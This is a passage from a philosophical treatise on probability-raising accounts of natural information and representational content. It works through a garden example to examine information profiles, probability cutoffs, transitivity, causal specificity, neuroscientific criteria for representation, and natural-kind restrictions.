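The indeterminacy charge relies on the premise that raising a probability determines what a state represents, and the infallibility charge relies on the premise that a state represents whatever it reliably depends on. Both premises derive a state's content from the information it carries, and a defender of the probability-raising account can reject them. On this reply, a state can harmlessly carry information about many things, because carrying information about something is not enough to represent it.

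The reply is plausible because Scarantino models natural information on the way evidence supports hypotheses, and one piece of evidence can support many hypotheses, including rival ones. A wet pavement is evidence both that it has rained and that someone has washed the street. Nobody thinks this is a defect in the theory of evidence. Scarantino also offers his account as a starting point that various theories of representation could share, and does not claim to derive representation from information.

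Research on learning also suggests that surplus information need not be a problem for animals, because they do not use all of it. Stegmann describes an effect called blocking, in which a rat first learns that a noise precedes a shock and is then given the noise and a light together before each shock. The light now raises the probability of a shock too, but when it later appears alone, the rat does not expect one, because the noise already predicted the shock. Species also differ in which connections they learn. Quails that became ill after drinking blue water learned to avoid blue water, but quails that became ill after drinking flavoured water did not learn to avoid the flavour, even though it also carried information about the illness.

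This reply protects the theory of information but leaves content for another theory to explain. A more ambitious reply is that the many pieces of information a state carries already form a single content.

### The whole profile as the content

Dretske considered a signal from a source with four equally likely states, whose probabilities given the signal are 0.07, 0.8, 0.07 and 0.06. He thought the best we could do was to say that the source is *probably* in the second state. In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a more complete description. He held that a signal's informational content consists in how it changes probabilities, and that we can write this content as a vector with one entry for each state, the pointwise mutual information between the signal and that state.

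We can calculate this vector for B by treating the garden as the source, with dog, fox and neither as its states. The entry for the dog is the base-2 logarithm of 0.662 / 0.10, or 2.73.

| State of the garden | Prior | Posterior given B | Entry in the vector (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.662 | 2.73 |
| Fox | 0.05 | 0.149 | 1.58 |
| Neither | 0.85 | 0.189 | −2.17 |

Skyrms's content for B is the vector ⟨2.73, 1.58, −2.17⟩. Scarantino thinks this is better than listing the posteriors alone, because even a signal that changed nothing would have posteriors. But he objects that the numbers aren't labelled with the states they belong to, so signals about entirely different things could have the same content, though he accepts that Skyrms could easily add labels. He also objects that the vector leaves out how probable each state ends up being, which is what a receiver most wants to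 know. In another garden, where there is a dog on 7.8% of occasions and a fox on 10%, a signal could have exactly the same vector as B but raise the probability of a dog to only 0.52.

Scarantino therefore includes both the change and the posterior for every state of the source. We can call the result the signal's profile.

The profile is the best answer so far to the indeterminacy charge. Anyone who knows the profile can work out the prior and posterior of every compound condition by adding up the probabilities of the relevant cells. In the garden with 12 cells, 12 priors and 12 posteriors determine the probabilities of all 4,094 conditions. We then don't have to choose between "dog", "fox" and "dog or fox" as B's content, because each describes part of the same profile.

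On a related view, the probability is part of the information. Smoke may carry the information that there is a fire with a probability of 0.5, but not the information that there is a fire. Scarantino and Piccinini describe natural information this way, and the philosopher D. M. Kraemer has defended a version of the view. Stegmann reports that Kraemer objects to the false information that Shea's definition allows. Probabilistic information avoids that result, but Kraemer thinks Dretske's theory cannot account for it. Dretske's definition would require the claim that fire has a probability of 0.5 to have a probability of its own, and Kraemer finds objective probabilities of this kind implausible. He concludes that only a sequence of signs carries probabilistic information. For Scarantino, a single puff of smoke can have a full profile, since past frequencies can be part of the background data.

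### A parallel in theories of causation

Probabilistic theories of causation face a similar problem with disjunctions, and Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, solves it in a similar way. On these theories, a cause makes its effect more probable. In an example Hitchcock takes from Paul Humphreys, patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose of a drug and 0.9 on a strong dose. To test whether the moderate dose causes recovery, we compare it with its absence, which is the disjunction "placebo or strong dose". If those two are equally common, the probability of recovery without a moderate dose is 0.55, so the moderate dose seems to prevent recovery.

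On a probability-raising account, moderate doses count as effective only if placebos are more than two and a half times as common as strong doses. Hitchcock imagines the manufacturer having to tell doctors that moderate doses work as long as they prescribe at least five placebos for every two strong doses. But whether a drug works should depend on chemistry and physiology, not on how often doctors prescribe the alternatives.

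Hitchcock concludes that causal relevance does not come in just a few kinds, such as positive and negative. The dose, treated as a variable, is causally relevant to recovery, and its relevance consists in the whole function that gives the probability of recovery for each dose. Saying that moderate doses cause recovery conveys part of this function, usually a comparison with the placebo. He also argues that a doctor needs only the function, since someone who knows the probability of recovery at every dose can weigh it against the side effects and the cost without knowing which doses count as "causes".

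A defender of profiles could say the same about information. "B carries information about dogs" would describe part of B's profile, and an animal that could respond to the whole profile would not need to know which part was the content.

Hitchcock's proposal differs from Skyrms's in that his function does not depend on how common each dose is. The counterpart in the garden is the probability of B in each state, which is 0.856 with a dog, 0.386 with a fox and 0.029 with neither. These figures would stay the same if foxes became more common, but the entries in Skyrms's vector would change because each depends on the overall probability of B. Hitchcock also does not need his function to be true or false of a particular patient, whereas a theory of content needs to specify when a particular occurrence of B is correct.

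### How the profile depends on the alternatives

Scarantino defines a profile for a source that can be in one of *n* states, so we need to know the states before we can calculate the profile. The next table shows B's vector for four ways of dividing up the same garden.

| Alternatives | Entries in the vector (bits) |
|---|---|
| Dog; fox; neither | 2.73; 1.58; −2.17 |
| Dog; no dog | 2.73; −1.41 |
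| Dog or fox; neither | 2.43; −2.17 |
| Dog, fox or neither with the retinal pattern; dog, fox or neither without it | 2.88 for each of the three with the pattern; −3.69 for each of the three without it |

The fox's entry is positive when the fox has its own cell, but when the fox is counted as one of the ways for there to be no dog, it belongs to a cell with a negative entry. In the last row, the vector distinguishes only the presence of the pattern from its absence, not a dog from a fox, because B depends on the animals only through the pattern. The posteriors still favour the dog, but only because the pattern occurs more often with a dog than with a fox.

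These results are consistent, and a finer profile determines every coarser one. Using the finest possible division would avoid the choice, but we would then learn from the vector only that B had occurred. That division would also separate the occasions on which B occurs from those on which it does not, so every cell in which B occurs would have the same entry, 2.95, and every other cell would have a posterior of 0.

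We therefore need to choose a division, and that choice determines much of what we wanted a theory of content to explain. Someone who divides the garden into dog, fox and neither has already decided that B concerns animals and not retinal patterns or gates. In the signalling games that Skyrms studies, a sender observes a state and a receiver acts on the sender's signal. Whoever sets up the game stipulates the states, but there is no such stipulation for a retina.

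A theory of information can tolerate this dependence on the choice of alternatives. Scarantino already makes information relative to background data, and he argues that it is still objective once the data are fixed, just as a car's speed is objective relative to an observer. We can make information relative to a set of alternatives in the same way. A theory of content cannot simply do this, because it was supposed to explain why one set of alternatives is the right one.

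### Whether a profile can be wrong

Suppose that a fox causes B. If the content of B is its profile, then B conveys, among other things, that the probability of a dog is 0.662. This content is correct because that is the probability given B, and it would be correct even if the garden were empty. Scarantino accepts the same result for an eagle call when no eagle is there, just as he and Piccinini did for the child at the doorbell. The profile answers the indeterminacy charge, but the infallibility charge applies in full if the profile is treated as content.

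A profile that gives a low probability to the actual state of the garden is not thereby mistaken, though one might answer that it is inaccurate. A forecast of a 66% chance of rain seems worse on a dry day than on a wet one, and we could likewise score B by how much probability it gives to the actual state, so that it does well when there is a dog and badly when there is a fox. But if it rains on exactly 66% of the days for which a forecaster gives that figure, the dry days do not show that any of the forecasts was wrong, whereas a person who takes a fox for a dog has made a mistake.

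Whether this matters depends on what the profile is for. Isaac (2018) defends a vector account of this kind as a theory of natural meaning, which is Grice's term for natural information. He argues that the account is implicit in Shannon's theory of communication and that the account gives a new perspective on the problem of misrepresentation. On Grice's view, natural meaning cannot be false, so a theory of it does not need to allow for error.

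Skyrms also derives a proposition from the vector, and the lack of error is harder to defend there. Scarantino explains that, for Skyrms, a signal's propositional content is the disjunction of all the states the signal does not rule out, meaning those with posteriors above 0. B rules out no state of the garden, so its propositional content is "dog or fox or neither", which is certain to be true.

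A signal that ruled out more states would have more specific content, but that content still could not be false. Any state in which the signal sometimes occurs has a posterior above 0 and is therefore one of the disjuncts, so the disjunction is true whenever the signal occurs. Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* argues on these grounds that Skyrms's account cannot allow for misrepresentation, a traditional difficulty for information-theoretic accounts of content.

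In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, rather than the information it actually carries. A separating equilibrium is a stable arrangement in which the sender uses a different signal for each state, and the nearest is the one closest to the population's present behaviour. Suppose that monkeys usually give a certain call for eagles but sometimes give it for vultures. If they would give it only for eagles at the nearest separating equilibrium, its content is that there is an eagle, and a call given for a vulture is false.

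The proposal allows for false content, but to apply it we have to know how the population's behaviour could change and which equilibrium counts as nearest, as well as the present probabilities. There may also be no separating equilibrium, for example when there are three states and only two signals. Like Skyrms's vector, the proposal starts from a list of states. It shows how a signal can be wrong about which of those states obtains, but not why they are the right states to list.

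Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao argue more generally in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that theorists implicitly rely on a richer notion of content than information theory provides when they describe such models. Many theorists have thought that information theory is enough to capture what the signals mean. The paper therefore distinguishes a signal's informational content from its functional content, which depends on the states that help to keep senders and receivers using the signal. The difference is especially important in cases of deception, because a deceptive signal still has its usual informational profile, which therefore cannot explain what is false about it.

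### What remains of the charges

A theory of content has to allow for error, so infallibility is a serious fault in such a theory, but it is not one in a theory of information. It is also harmless for a theory of information to imply that a signal carries information about many things, though this shows that a theory of representation needs something more.

Indeterminacy is more complicated, because it leaves some difficulty even for a theory of information. Stegmann distinguishes two projects that such a theory might pursue. One is to describe certain probabilistic relations and explain why they matter to organisms. The number of conditions a state makes more probable doesn't matter to this project. The other is to explain what scientists mean by "information". When a biologist writes that a vervet monkey's alarm call carries information about eagles, the claim seems to single out eagles.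 But on a probability-raising account, the call also carries information about the weather if eagles hunt more often on clear days.

The best answer is probably the one Hitchcock gives for causal claims. The biologist reports the part of the profile relevant to the question at hand, and the rest is true but irrelevant. Scarantino adds that scientists sometimes mean something stronger, that the call *represents* an eagle. That claim singles out one condition, but a theory of content has to explain why it is that one. The theory cannot appeal to the biologist's interests, because the call was about eagles before any biologist studied it.

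## Setting a threshold on how much the probability must rise

The simplest way to reduce the number of conditions that a state carries information about is to require more than a bare rise in probability. A *posterior cutoff* requires B to raise the probability of X to at least a certain value, such as 0.9. A *difference cutoff* sets a minimum for P(X|B) − P(X), and a *ratio cutoff* sets one for P(X|B) / P(X). Each can exclude weak connections, such as the one between B and a broken latch on the garden gate.

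### The cutoffs in the garden

The next table applies four cutoffs to the five conditions from the first garden table. The last column covers a wider range of conditions. Describing the garden by which animal is there, if any, and whether the retinal pattern occurs gives 6 cells, and B raises the probability of 31 conditions formed by combining these cells.

| Cutoff | Which of the five pass | How many of the 31 pass |
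|---|---|---|
| Posterior of at least 0.6 | Retinal pattern, dog or fox, dog | 19 |
| Posterior of at least 0.9 | Retinal pattern | 7 |
| Difference of at least 0.5 | Retinal pattern, dog or fox, dog | 16 |
| Ratio of at least 6 | Retinal pattern, dog | 11 |

A posterior cutoff of 0.6 admits "dog", but it also admits "dog or fox". Any cutoff that admits "dog" must also admit "dog or fox", because if X entails Y, then Y is at least as probable as X given B. A cutoff of 0.9 excludes both and admits only the retinal pattern and six weaker conditions that follow from it, such as "retinal pattern or fox".

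Without the requirement of a rise, a posterior cutoff would admit even more. Roche and Shogenji point out in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* that it would then admit everything that follows from a condition it admits. "No fox" follows from "dog", so it would pass a cutoff of 0.6 even though B lowers its probability. They also define a stricter relation, which requires the evidence to raise a condition's probability from at or below the cutoff to above it. With a cutoff of 0.5, this excludes "dog or heads", which already had a probability of 0.55, but not "dog or fox", which B raises from 0.15 to 0.811.

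A ratio cutoff of 6 excludes "dog or fox", whose ratio is 5.41. However, adding an irrelevant conjunct leaves the ratio unchanged, so the cutoff admits "dog and heads" and "dog and winning ticket" along with "dog". The posterior probability of "dog and winning ticket" is less than one in a million. The cutoff also excludes "fox" but admits "fox and retinal pattern", which has a ratio of 7.34.

In general, posterior cutoffs let in weaker conditions, ratio cutoffs let in stronger ones, and difference cutoffs let in some of each. A difference cutoff of 0.5 admits "dog or fox" and excludes "dog and heads", but it would admit the conjunction of "dog" with an irrelevant claim that is very likely to be true. For example, if someone in another town tosses a coin four times, the probability that at least one toss lands tails is 15/16. The difference for "dog and at least one toss lands tails" is then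 0.562 × 15/16, or 0.527.

We could also combine cutoffs, requiring a posterior of at least 0.6 and a ratio of at least 6. In the garden, this excludes both "dog or fox" and "dog and heads", and only 8 of the 31 conditions pass. But excluding both depends on how common foxes are. If there were a fox on 2% of occasions instead of 5%, and the garden were empty on 88%, "dog or fox" would have a posterior of 0.786 and a ratio of 6.55, so it would pass both cutoffs. If everything that passed were part of B's content, "dog or fox" would become part of that content merely because foxes had become rarer.

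### Conjunctions

Dretske's first reason for requiring certainty was that a lower posterior cutoff lets a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. The failure can be worse with more than two pieces.

Suppose that an animal is in one of 20 rooms. Rooms 1 to 5 each have a probability of 0.15, and the other 15 rooms share the remaining 0.25 equally. A signal then makes all 20 rooms equally probable, at 0.05 each. For each of rooms 1 to 5, the probability that the animal is not in that room rises from 0.85 to 0.95. With a posterior cutoff of 0.9, the signal carries all five of these pieces of information. But their conjunction, that the animal is in one of rooms 6 to 20, has a posterior of only 0.75, so the signal does not carry it.

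A higher cutoff below 1 does not solve the problem. The same failure occurs with a cutoff of 0.99 if there are 200 rooms, the first 50 have a probability of 0.015 each, and the signal again makes all the rooms equally probable. The probability of "not in room 1" then rises from 0.985 to 0.995, which is above the cutoff, and the same is true for each of the other 49 rooms. But the probability of the conjunction of all 50 conditions rises only to 0.75.

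Difference and ratio cutoffs can fail in the opposite direction. In the case with 20 rooms, the probability of the conjunction rises from 0.25 to 0.75, a difference of 0.5 and a ratio of 3. The probability of each conjunct rises by only 0.1, a ratio of about 1.12. With a difference cutoff of 0.3 or a ratio cutoff of 2, the signal would carry the information that the animal is not in any of the first five rooms, but not that it is not in room 1.

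Suppes does not think that the failure for conjunctions is an objection. He says that it is a standard fact about probability, and that we are often more sceptical of a conclusion that depends on many different kinds of evidence because we doubt that all the premises are reliable together. Similarly, a careful author can believe every sentence in a long book while doubting that the book is free of mistakes.

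This is a good defense of graded information. Someone who knows the posteriors for all 20 rooms is not missing anything, and can see why the conjunction is less probable than its conjuncts. But a cutoff turns these degrees into yes-or-no verdicts, which leave out the probabilities that explain the difference. A theory that uses the verdicts to assign content would have to say that the signal represents that the animal is absent from each of five rooms, but not that it is absent from all five.

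### Copying

Dretske's second reason for requiring certainty was the xerox principle, on which information passed on by every link in a chain is passed on by the whole chain. In one of his examples, a pattern of sound carries the information that a doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske thinks that information could not flow without this principle. Perception depends on long chains of events, and a chain would be useless for communication if information could be lost along it even when every link passed it on.

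A line of beacons shows how quickly a posterior cutoff violates the principle. The keeper of the first beacon always lights it when there is a fire, and each later keeper always lights theirs on seeing the previous one lit. But keepers also sometimes light their beacons by mistake, so when a beacon is lit, the probability that the previous one is lit is only 0.95, and when the first beacon is lit, the probability of a fire is also 0.95. Since there is no fire if any beacon is unlit, the probability of a fire given that a particular beacon is lit is the product of the probabilities for the links up to that beacon.

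| Links between the fire and the beacon | Probability of a fire, given that the beacon is lit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.903 |
| 3 | 0.857 |
| 13 | 0.513 |
| 14 | 0.488 |

With a cutoff of 0.9, the third beacon carries the information that the second is lit, and the second carries the information that there is a fire, but the third does not carry the information that there is a fire. By the fourteenth link, a fire is less likely than not, but its probability can still have risen greatly. If there is a fire on 1% of nights, a fire is about 49 times as probable when the last beacon is lit.

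Difference and ratio cutoffs can also violate the principle. In the garden, B raises the probability of the retinal pattern, and the pattern raises the probability of a dog. Because the pattern screens off the dog from B, B must also raise the probability of a dog. The next table shows how this inference can fail when we require each rise to meet a cutoff.

| | B to pattern | Pattern to dog | B to dog | A cutoff that breaks the chain |
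|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.933 | 0.709 | 0.662 | 0.7 |
| Difference | 0.806 | 0.609 | 0.562 | 0.6 |
| Ratio | 7.34 | 7.09 | 6.62 | 7 |

In each row, both links pass the cutoff in the last column, but the connection between B and the dog does not.

The problem extends beyond these measures. Roche, in *Evidential support, transitivity, and screening-off*, considers any measure that meets two conditions. It must distinguish rises in probability from falls, and it must depend on two probabilities, such as the posterior and the prior, increasing with the first and decreasing with the second. He lists 23 measures from the literature that meet this second condition. He argues that, on any measure meeting both, support is no longer transitive once we require it to reach a certain degree, even when there is screening off. Adding a posterior cutoff does not restore transitivity.

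Roche's argument for the general case, without screening off, uses a family of probability distributions with one adjustable number. In every distribution, the first condition supports the last less strongly than it supports the middle one, and less strongly than the middle one supports the last. For any cutoff, Roche can set the number so that the first condition's support for the last exactly equals the cutoff. The first condition's support for the middle one and the middle one's support for the last then both exceed the cutoff, but the first condition's support for the last does not.

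Suppes expects information to decay along a chain, and the beacons are a clear example. But a cutoff does not describe gradual decay. The probability of a fire falls by about 5% with every link, yet with a cutoff of 0.9 the information is fully present at the second beacon and absent at the third, even though nothing special happens between them. Dretske's objection is therefore strong against a cutoff but weak against a theory that only gives the probabilities.

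A cutoff of 1 preserves both conjunctions and chains, because if two conditions are certain, so is their conjunction, and certainty passes along any number of links. But very few signals meet this cutoff, and those that do still carry many nested pieces of information.

### The charge of arbitrariness

Roche and Sober also object to any posterior cutoff below 1 by asking why a theorist should set it at 0.95 and not at 0.949. Dretske's third reason for requiring certainty is similar. He argues that no lower cutoff would preserve the connection between information and knowledge without being arbitrary. In his example of the bag of balls, someone who draws blindly seems not to know that the ball is red even if the bag holds 9,999 red balls and 1 white one. If so, knowledge does not begin at any proportion of red balls short of all of them.

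One reply is that a vague threshold is tolerable. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but "bald" is still a useful word. Scarantino similarly expects that we will often describe a signal's support for a condition by giving an approximate figure or calling it high. The threshold could also vary with the circumstances. Roche and Shogenji leave open the possibility that the cutoff for accepting a hypothesis is higher when more is at stake.

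The reply works for information, because if a posterior falls in the vague region around the cutoff, we can simply report the posterior. The reply works less well for content, because content determines whether a state is correct. When a fox causes B, B is false if its content is "dog" and true if its content is "dog or fox". It would be strange if the difference between a mistake and a correct perception depended on which side of a vague boundary a probability fell.

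Posterior cutoffs have a more serious problem than arbitrariness. Even if someone found an excellent reason for setting the cutoff at exactly 0.6, "dog or fox" would still have a higher posterior than "dog", and the cutoff would still admit both. Roche and Sober therefore hold that lowering the required probability from 1 to some high value does not let a theory of this kind solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem.

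### Letting use set the bar

A second reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that the users of a sign determine how strong a correlation has to be. Stegmann discusses a version that the philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed in 2004, in which a correlation counts if it is "strong enough to have actually influenced sign use" through learning or genetic selection. The theorist then does not have to choose a number, because how much correlation is enough depends on each creature's history.

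Suppose that a hen has an internal state with the same probabilities as B. Fleeing uses 1 unit of energy and always saves her, but she loses 10 units if she stays when there is a fox. Fleeing is better on average when the probability of a fox is above 0.1. This probability is normally 0.05, so she should stay, but given B it is 0.149, so she should flee. Natural selection could therefore favour hens that flee when the state occurs. If she lost only 5 units by staying when there is a fox, fleeing would be better only above 0.2, and the same rise in probability would not change what she should do. In both cases the energy losses set the threshold for the correlation between B and foxes, so it is not arbitrary.

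Stegmann observes that Millikan's wording requires the correlation to have influenced use already, not just to be usable. Information is then a relation between a sign, what it is a sign of, and a user with the right history. On Shea's definition, by contrast, a correlation can carry information before any creature has used it. Stegmann says that, if we take Millikan's condition literally, the world contains only correlations until organisms exploit them, and the correlations then become information for those organisms.

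This makes it harder to use information to explain how creatures come to use signs. The first hens to benefit from fleeing benefited because the state made a fox more probable. That correlation had not yet influenced how hens used the state, so on Millikan's condition it was not yet information. Probability raising explains their success, and calling the correlation information afterwards adds nothing. Millikan may be willing to accept this. According to Stegmann, she later gave up the view that natural information is an objective commodity and described it as an affordance, something that exists only relative to a creature that can use it.

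A threshold set by use may also be low. Rescorla's rats formed a strong association even when a tone raised the probability of a shock only from 0 to 0.2. If a difference of 0.2 were enough in the garden example too, B would carry information about the retinal pattern, about "dog or fox", about "dog", and even about "dog and heads". Several conditions can still meet a higher threshold, because a creature that benefits from B's correlation with dogs also depends on B's correlation with the retinal pattern. Past use can explain why a correlation was strong enough to matter, but it would have to do more than set a threshold to select one of these conditions as the content.

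## Restricting the candidates to specific, natural or causal conditions

A theorist can limit which conditions are eligible to be a state's content, instead of setting a threshold for the rise in probability. One suggestion is that a state is about something *specific*, which can mean two things. A condition is specific if it is logically strong. For example, "dog with the gate open" is more specific than "dog" because it entails "dog" and adds something. A signal, on the other hand, is specific to a condition if it occurs under few others. A smoke alarm that only smoke can set off is more specific than one that steam also sets off. A signal that is specific in this second sense can still have a logically weak condition as its content, since the first alarm doesn't indicate where the smoke is or what is burning.

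### The most specific condition

Dretske requires content to be specific in the logical sense. As Roche and Sober summarize his theory, a state's content must be the logically strongest information the state carries, on his strict definition of information. A signal that makes it certain that a figure is a square therefore has the content "square", not "rectangle".

This requirement works only because Dretske demands certainty. If a signal makes each of several conditions certain, it also makes their conjunction certain. The conjunction of everything the signal makes certain is therefore the strongest condition that it makes certain.

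Even then, the strongest condition may not be the one we want. The strongest condition that B makes certain is B itself, and excluding B from the candidates helps only partly. Suppose that B occurred only with the retinal pattern, and the pattern only with a dog. B would then make both certain, so the strongest remaining condition would be "dog and retinal pattern". The requirement would combine the links of the causal chain into one content instead of choosing between them.

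If any rise in probability is enough, there may be no strongest condition, because B also raises the probability of "dog" combined with an irrelevant conjunct. For example, "dog and the coin lands heads" is stronger than "dog", "dog and the coin lands heads twice in a row" is stronger still, and more tosses can be added indefinitely.

We could stop the series by allowing only conditions stated in terms of a fixed set of cells, but then several conditions tie for strongest. With the 12 cells formed from the animals, the retinal pattern and the gate, B raises the probability of each of the six cells in which the pattern occurs, such as "dog, retinal pattern, gate shut" and "no animal, retinal pattern, gate open". Each of the six is as strong as a condition can be in these terms, and they are mutually exclusive.

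Combining the requirement with a posterior cutoff seems more promising. The next table leaves out the gate. For each cutoff, it shows the strongest condition that B makes more probable and that passes the cutoff.

| Posterior cutoff | Strongest condition that passes | Posterior given B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Dog and retinal pattern | 0.661 |
| 0.8 | Retinal pattern, and a dog or fox | 0.808 |
| 0.9 | Retinal pattern | 0.933 |

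Each cutoff gives a single answer, but that answer always includes the retinal pattern, and whether it also includes the dog depends on the cutoff we choose. The single answer at 0.6 also disappears if we add conditions about someone in another town who tosses a coin four times. "Dog and retinal pattern, and at least one toss lands heads" has a posterior of 0.620, and so does the same condition with tails. Both pass, but their conjunction has a posterior of 0.578 and fails, so no passing condition is stronger than all the others.

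### Causal specificity

Philosophers of biology have studied the other kind of specificity as a property of causes. James Woodward's *Causation in biology* (2010) connects it with two ideas. One is David Lewis's notion of influence, on which many different changes to a cause would each change its effect in a corresponding way. The other is the ideal that each cause has one effect and each effect has one cause. A thermometer, for example, depends on temperature more specifically than a frost alarm does, because its reading differs for every temperature, while the alarm only distinguishes temperatures above freezing from those below.

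In *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, Lüchinger (2022) explains the idea in terms of control. A switch with two positions, one for on and one for off, gives complete control over a light. A switch with a third position that also turns the light on still gives complete control, but one of its positions is unnecessary. If the light is on half the time whatever the switch's position, the switch gives no control.

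In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues propose a measure based on information theory. Lüchinger uses the version that measures the mutual information between cause and effect when someone intervenes to set the cause's value. This intervention prevents common causes from contributing to the result. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces our uncertainty, or entropy, about the other.

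The switch with three positions shows why mutual information alone may not fully measure a cause's specificity. If the positions are equally likely, the light has an entropy of 0.918 bits, and setting the switch removes all of it. But seeing the light leaves, on average, 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the switch, because "on" is compatible with two positions. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) therefore uses mutual information to measure only one dimension of Woodward's specificity and the variation of causal information to measure a second. The variation of information is the sum of the uncertainties that each variable leaves about the other. It is 0.667 bits for this switch and 0 for the switch with two positions.

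Griffiths and colleagues show that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states. In the garden, the mutual information between B and the animals (dog, fox or neither) is 0.29 bits. Making the three states equally common would raise it to 0.40 bits without changing the probability of B in each state.

Some theorists always use a uniform distribution. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) does so for "effective information", which it says others rediscovered as "causal specificity". Effective information increases with how reliably each cause determines its effect and decreases with how often different causes lead to the same effect. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) instead lets the investigator specify the distribution. A uniform distribution doesn't depend on how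 common foxes are, but it still depends on how we divide up the states. If we counted two breeds of dog separately, dogs would get twice the weight.

### Whether specificity is just a larger rise in probability

If specificity only measured how much a cause changes the probability of its effect, requiring specificity would amount to setting another cutoff. Lüchinger tests whether specificity and probabilistic difference-making vary together by comparing measures of them in 729 probability distributions for a cause and an effect with two values each. To measure probabilistic difference-making, he takes the probability of a value of the cause when a given value of the effect occurs, and its probability when that value of the effect does not occur. He divides the difference between these probabilities by their sum, squares the result, and averages over all pairs of cause and effect values.

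The two measures are loosely correlated, but they often disagree. The next table shows two of his cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the cause | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the effect with the cause | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the effect without the cause | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Specificity (bits) | 0.378 | 0.358 |
| Difference-making | 0.496 | 0.563 |

The cause in case 2 makes more of a difference but is less specific. Lüchinger finds similar disagreements when he holds the overall probability of the effect fixed, and when he holds that of the cause fixed. He concedes that rejecting his measure of difference-making would seriously weaken his argument. But a simpler comparison gives the same result for cases 1 and 2, since the cause changes the probability of the effect by 0.7 in the first and by 0.8 in the second. Specificity also depends on how often the cause varies,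 and the cause is present less often in case 2.

Specificity is therefore a different requirement from a large rise in probability, but it is a poor way to reduce the number of candidates. A cause has some specificity whenever its values make any difference to the probability of the effect, so requiring specificity above zero excludes no cause that raises the probability of B. Requiring a high degree of specificity favours the causes nearest to B, because mutual information with B cannot rise as we move back along a causal chain. For example, B has 0.45 bits of mutual information with the presence or absence of the retinal pattern, but only 0.29 bits with the presence or absence of the animals.

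### Sensitivity and specificity in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a practical version of this problem when they have to decide what a neural response represents. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, set out four criteria that they think researchers already use implicitly. Two of these are sensitivity and specificity. (In medical testing, the same words refer to the rates of true positives and true negatives, which are different quantities.)

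A response is sensitive to a feature of the environment if we can infer the feature from the response. It is specific to the feature if we can infer the response from the feature, so that little else makes the response vary. Sensitivity is the mutual information between the feature and the response divided by the entropy of the feature, and specificity is the same mutual information divided by the entropy of the response. Each ranges from 0 to 1. In the next table, the response is the presence or absence of B.

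| Feature | Sensitivity of B | Specificity of B |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal pattern or no pattern | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Dog or no dog | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Some animal or neither | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Dog, fox or neither | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Dog, fox or neither, combined with heads or tails | 0.16 | 0.52 |

Sensitivity is low for features with a lot of detail that B does not reveal, such as the result of a coin toss. Specificity is low for features that omit much of what affects B, so it is lower for a feature that leaves out foxes than for one that includes them. Adding detail to a feature, even irrelevant detail, never lowers B's specificity to it, which is why the last two rows have the same specificity. Requiring both to be high would exclude the feature with the coin. But "dog or no dog" ranks above "some animal or neither" on sensitivity and below it on specificity, and the retinal pattern ranks highest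 on both.

The other two criteria are invariance and functionality. A response to one feature is invariant to another if changing the second while holding the first fixed does not affect the response. Functionality requires later processes in the brain to use the information. Pohl and colleagues also consider whether a response remains sensitive to a feature when we hold other features fixed. An earlier paper, *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022), uses the word "specificity" for roughly this test.

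Pohl and colleagues illustrate the test with apples. Suppose that red apples tend to be ripe and green ones do not, and that a neural response depends only on colour. The response will seem sensitive to ripeness. If the researchers also present green apples that are ripe, they will find that the response carries no information about ripeness among apples of the same colour.

This test excludes mere correlates well. Once we know whether it is day or night, the shops being open makes no further difference to activity in the photoreceptors. But in the garden example, the test also excludes the dog, because the retinal pattern screens off the dog from B, just as an apple's colour screens off its ripeness from the response. If B represents a dog, the test is wrong whenever the retinal pattern is among the features we hold fixed.

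In practice, researchers avoid this result by choosing which features to compare. For example, they debate whether parietal cortex represents the number of items in a display. In one study that Pohl and colleagues discuss, the number to which responses were tuned varied with the size of the items, so parietal cortex may represent a mixture of number and size. The alternatives are all features of the display, and nobody proposes that the response represents a state of the retina. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on which features researchers include, and they do not offer the framework as an account of what a representation is.

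The criteria also don't favour simple features over compound ones. Pohl and colleagues describe a response that occurs when exactly one of two features is present. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, the response has no sensitivity to either feature alone, but its sensitivity and specificity to this compound condition are both 1. They reasonably conclude that the response represents the compound. To exclude compound conditions in general, we would need a reason that does not come from the probabilities.

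### Natural kinds

One such reason is that only some conditions correspond to real divisions in nature. In 1999, the philosopher Robert Rupert proposed a theory on which a state represents the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. A natural kind, such as gold or dogs, is a class whose members belong together however we group them. B raises the probability of the condition "either a dog with the gate shut, or a fox with the gate open and no retinal pattern". Nothing in nature unites these cases, so restricting the candidates to natural kinds excludes this condition. It also excludes "dog and heads".

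Artiga and Sebastián present a dilemma for the restriction. A state typically depends more strongly on its nearer causes, such as photons and neural states earlier in the visual system, than on the object in front of the eyes. If these nearer causes count as natural kinds, they remain candidates, and the theory still assigns contents that are too proximal. If they do not, the theory excludes too much, because some cognitive states do represent photons or neural states.

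They think Rupert probably faces the first horn. He accepts as a kind anything that is theoretically interesting and useful in a successful science, as long as that science does not appeal to representation. Photons clearly qualify, and many types of neural state probably do too.

This liberal view also allows some disjunctions. Dogs and foxes both belong to the family Canidae, a group that biologists study. If no other members of the family visit the garden, "there is a canid in the garden" is true exactly when "there is a dog or a fox in the garden" is true. The restriction excludes arbitrary combinations, but natural kinds can contain other natural kinds, so a theory still has to explain why B represents dogs and not canids.

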